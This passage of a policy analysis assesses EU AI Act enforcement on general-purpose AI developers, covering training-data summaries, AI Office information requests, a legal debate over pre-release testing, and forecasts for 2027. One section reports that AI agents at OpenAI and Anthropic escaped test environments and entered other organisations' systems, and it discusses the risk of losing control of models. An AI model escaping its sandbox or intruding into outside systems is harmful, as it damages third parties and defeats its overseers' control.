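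The Swiss result makes it hard to argue that the template was too unclear to fill in. But a small developer may have less to explain. Bria AI, for example, trains only on licensed material, so it has little to disclose. Larger companies may fear that a full answer would help someone sue them.

Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which continued the count. The August figures below come from the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the December figures come from its *GPAI Training Transparency*.

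| | January 2026 | 7 August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries found | 5 | 39 | 80 |
| Models that seem to lack a required summary | Not counted | 20 | 46 |
| Chinese developers with a summary | 0 | 1 | 4 |

OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no training data summaries in March 2026, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. All three had published at least one by the week enforcement began. Similarly, the AI Accountability Lab found no summaries for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5 or 4.6, but found them for the later Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5.

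The number of missing summaries also grew, but compliance didn't necessarily get worse. Developers released many more models in those months, and in August the lab decided to count closely related models separately. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries, and some of those models might be covered by summaries it wrote for whole model families. In the other direction, the 80 include a few old Microsoft models whose summaries are not due until 2027.

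### What the summaries are worth

Most leading developers have now published something, but the quality is poor. In December the lab gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+, as did Muse Spark from Meta, which refused the code.

A typical summary names Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, but not the edition the company used. In August the AI Accountability Lab found no provider that had listed the websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain filters for illegal content. A newspaper would learn little from these summaries about whether a company trained on its articles.

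To reward companies that disclose more, the researchers counted optional fields as mandatory, so a C grade doesn't prove a legal breach. The pattern still resembles the EU's chemical registrations, which companies filed on time but often with important information missing.

Outsiders know even less about the safety duties, because companies send their reports to the AI Office and don't have to publish them in full. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published safety policy. Several began publishing in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, so the Act can't be the only reason companies publish these policies.

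The closest thing to a score comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules and asks expert reviewers to grade companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) found in December 2025 that companies' practices fell short of the code, for instance on independent oversight and measurable risk thresholds. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first, Meta fourth and Mistral last. Mistral had signed the whole code and Meta none of it, so a signature was a poor guide to how reviewers judged a company's safety work.

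### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls this the end of the grace period and describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he has seen both phases, but he has an interest in companies taking the change seriously.

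Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission chose companies that had not published a training summary or had ignored its informal questions. DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent had no known summary in early August, but each had one by December. The Commission's questions may have prompted these summaries, although nobody has published the list of companies that received them.

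If a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can repeat it and then fine the company. It can also evaluate a model itself, order changes or impose a fine of up to 3% of yearly sales for breaking the rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

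The first serious test came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. The Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November it was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

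On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Reuters relayed the report. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Four months from new powers to a planned investigation is fairly quick, but Axel Voss, a German MEP, said that enforcement was not at the level he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The AI Office has about 140 staff, of whom 40 work on AI safety and have to check the work of some of the richest companies in the world (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In November, an open letter from three organisations, two MEPs and several researchers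 warned that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

### Whether the rules cover testing before release

The AI Act exempts research and, generally, testing before a model's release. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the Commission can't punish the companies for them. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

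The disagreement is about when the duty to assess risks begins. The narrow reading is that the rules don't cover a model until a company releases it. The wider reading is that a company that sells frontier models must also manage the risks that arise while it builds them. The text supports the narrow reading more plainly, but the wider one fits the purpose of the rules better, because a model that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not it has been released.

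If a company later sells the model that escaped, the Commission could ask whether the company's risk assessment took the escape into account. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". An investigation could therefore end in a fine without settling how far the exemption reaches.

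If the narrow reading prevails, the Act will not cover this risk, so keeping its deadlines will not protect people from it.

### Which earlier cases fit

Developers of frontier models can't use the best excuse of medical device makers, a queue for certificates, because their models don't need a certificate from a notified body. They can also follow the code of practice instead of waiting for harmonised standards.

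The card payment rule is a closer precedent. Most transactions broke it until its grace period ended, even though most merchants could already comply. Frontier developers likewise published few summaries while nobody could fine them, and many more around the date when the Commission gained that power.

But the comparison has limits. During the card payment grace period, banks and payment companies had to take set steps and report their progress. The AI Office held its dialogues in private, so the public could not see which companies were falling behind. It is also much harder to judge whether a company has adequately assessed the risk of losing control of its model than to check whether a shopper has confirmed a payment with a phone.

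The two cases also differ in who bears the losses from late compliance. Banks bear part of the cost of card fraud, so they had some reason to comply early. An AI developer bears little of the loss if criminals use its model to attack a water company, although its reputation may suffer. In that respect frontier models are closer to diesel cars, whose exhaust mostly harms third parties.

Having the Commission as the single enforcer should help, because it can fine an AI developer directly. When hen farmers missed their deadline, it could only take governments to court. But pressure on that one institution may be enough to slow enforcement. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July 2026, The Next Web reports. Michael McNamara, the Irish MEP, worries that Washington would treat AI fines as another attack on American business (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU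 rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*).

### What a delay costs when models improve quickly

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise by about 19 points during a 16-month delay like the one for hiring software. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous one.

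The index measures ability, not danger, and a more capable model can also be better protected. But if danger does grow with ability, the last months of a delay cost more than the first. Suppose a missing rule allows one unit of harm in the first month, and that the monthly harm doubles every eight months. Over 16 months the total is

∫₀¹⁶ 2^(t/8) dt = (8 / ln 2) × (2² − 1) ≈ 35 units,

compared with 16 if the harm stayed constant. Two thirds of it falls in the second half. These numbers are invented, but on any such path, shortening a long delay by a few months prevents a disproportionate share of the harm.

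However, fast progress makes the transition period for older models less harmful. By August 2027, the best models from before August 2025 will be about 28 points behind the frontier if the trend continues, and few people will still be using them. A diesel car sold during a delay stays on the road much longer. Models that anyone can download are an exception, since copies may stay in use for years.

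Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that companies might call new models updates of old ones to keep the later deadline. This does not seem to have become the norm so far, since OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries for several versions with numbers such as 5.5 and 4.8.

### The case for more time, and against it

Companies had a reasonable case for a few months of leniency when the duties began in 2025. The code of practice was due that May, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties applied. The template for training summaries followed on 24 July, nine days before. But the template was only six pages long, and a year was more time than it called for.

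A better argument today is that regulators may not yet know what to demand. As Bertuzzi points out, officials have little experience with frontier models, and scientists disagree on how to prevent large-scale harm. A badly reasoned first decision could lead companies to spend money on the wrong precautions, or it could be overturned in court and discourage later decisions. The AI Office is also small and competes for experts with the companies it supervises.

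But waiting is useful only if it brings new information, and in this field much of that information comes from enforcement. The EU spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed to share it in June 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, had explained that such access would become mandatory only in August. The clearest known drawback of the grace period is that officials had to negotiate for access to a model whose hacking abilities already worried them.

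The Commission can also learn without suspending the duties. The law only requires companies to assess and reduce risks, and most of the detail is in the code, which can change without a new law. Pausing the duties until 2028, as at least one lobby paper has proposed, would leave the Commission with less to learn from.

A third possibility is that the Commission enforces on time but only in part. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, fears that the Commission will spend its resources on cyberattacks and loss of control and neglect harms such as discrimination. The Commission has 40 people working on safety, so it will have to choose. Companies might then have something like a continuing grace period for every duty that gets little news coverage.

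### Forecasts for 2027

The duties for new models have about a 95% chance of still being in force in August 2027 without having been postponed. Legislators could easily have postponed them in 2026 but didn't, and enforcement has begun. The August 2027 deadline for older models has about a 90% chance of staying unchanged. At the pace of the last amendment, a proposal to postpone it would have had to come by 25 November 2026 to pass in time, though legislators have passed urgent delays in under two months.

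There is about a 75% chance that the Commission will open formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of March 2027, and about a 15% chance that it will fine any frontier developer under the AI Act by the end of that year. A fine is much less likely because the Commission must first gather evidence, set out its findings and hear the company, which it has never done under the Act. Both figures are judgements, and a trade dispute with the United States could lower them.

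| Sign to watch | If it happens | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Commission opens proceedings by the end of March 2027 | The chance of a fine by the end of 2027 rises to about 20% | The chance falls to about 5% |
| Its findings treat testing before release as covered | Developers will probably apply their safety rules to unreleased models | Escapes during tests stay largely outside the Act unless legislators change it |
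| It orders a large developer to correct a training summary | Other developers will probably add detail too | Most summaries stay as vague as they are now |
| It evaluates a frontier model itself, with access beyond what the public gets | Companies have to expect checks on what they declare | Compliance on safety remains mostly a matter of trust |
| The AI safety unit grows well beyond 40 people | Enforcement can cover more than the latest incident | Duties that attract little attention go largely unchecked |

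The order to correct a summary would be the easiest of these to interpret. Summaries are public, and researchers already grade them. The same companies will release new models within months, so the effect on their next summaries should be visible before the end of 2027.
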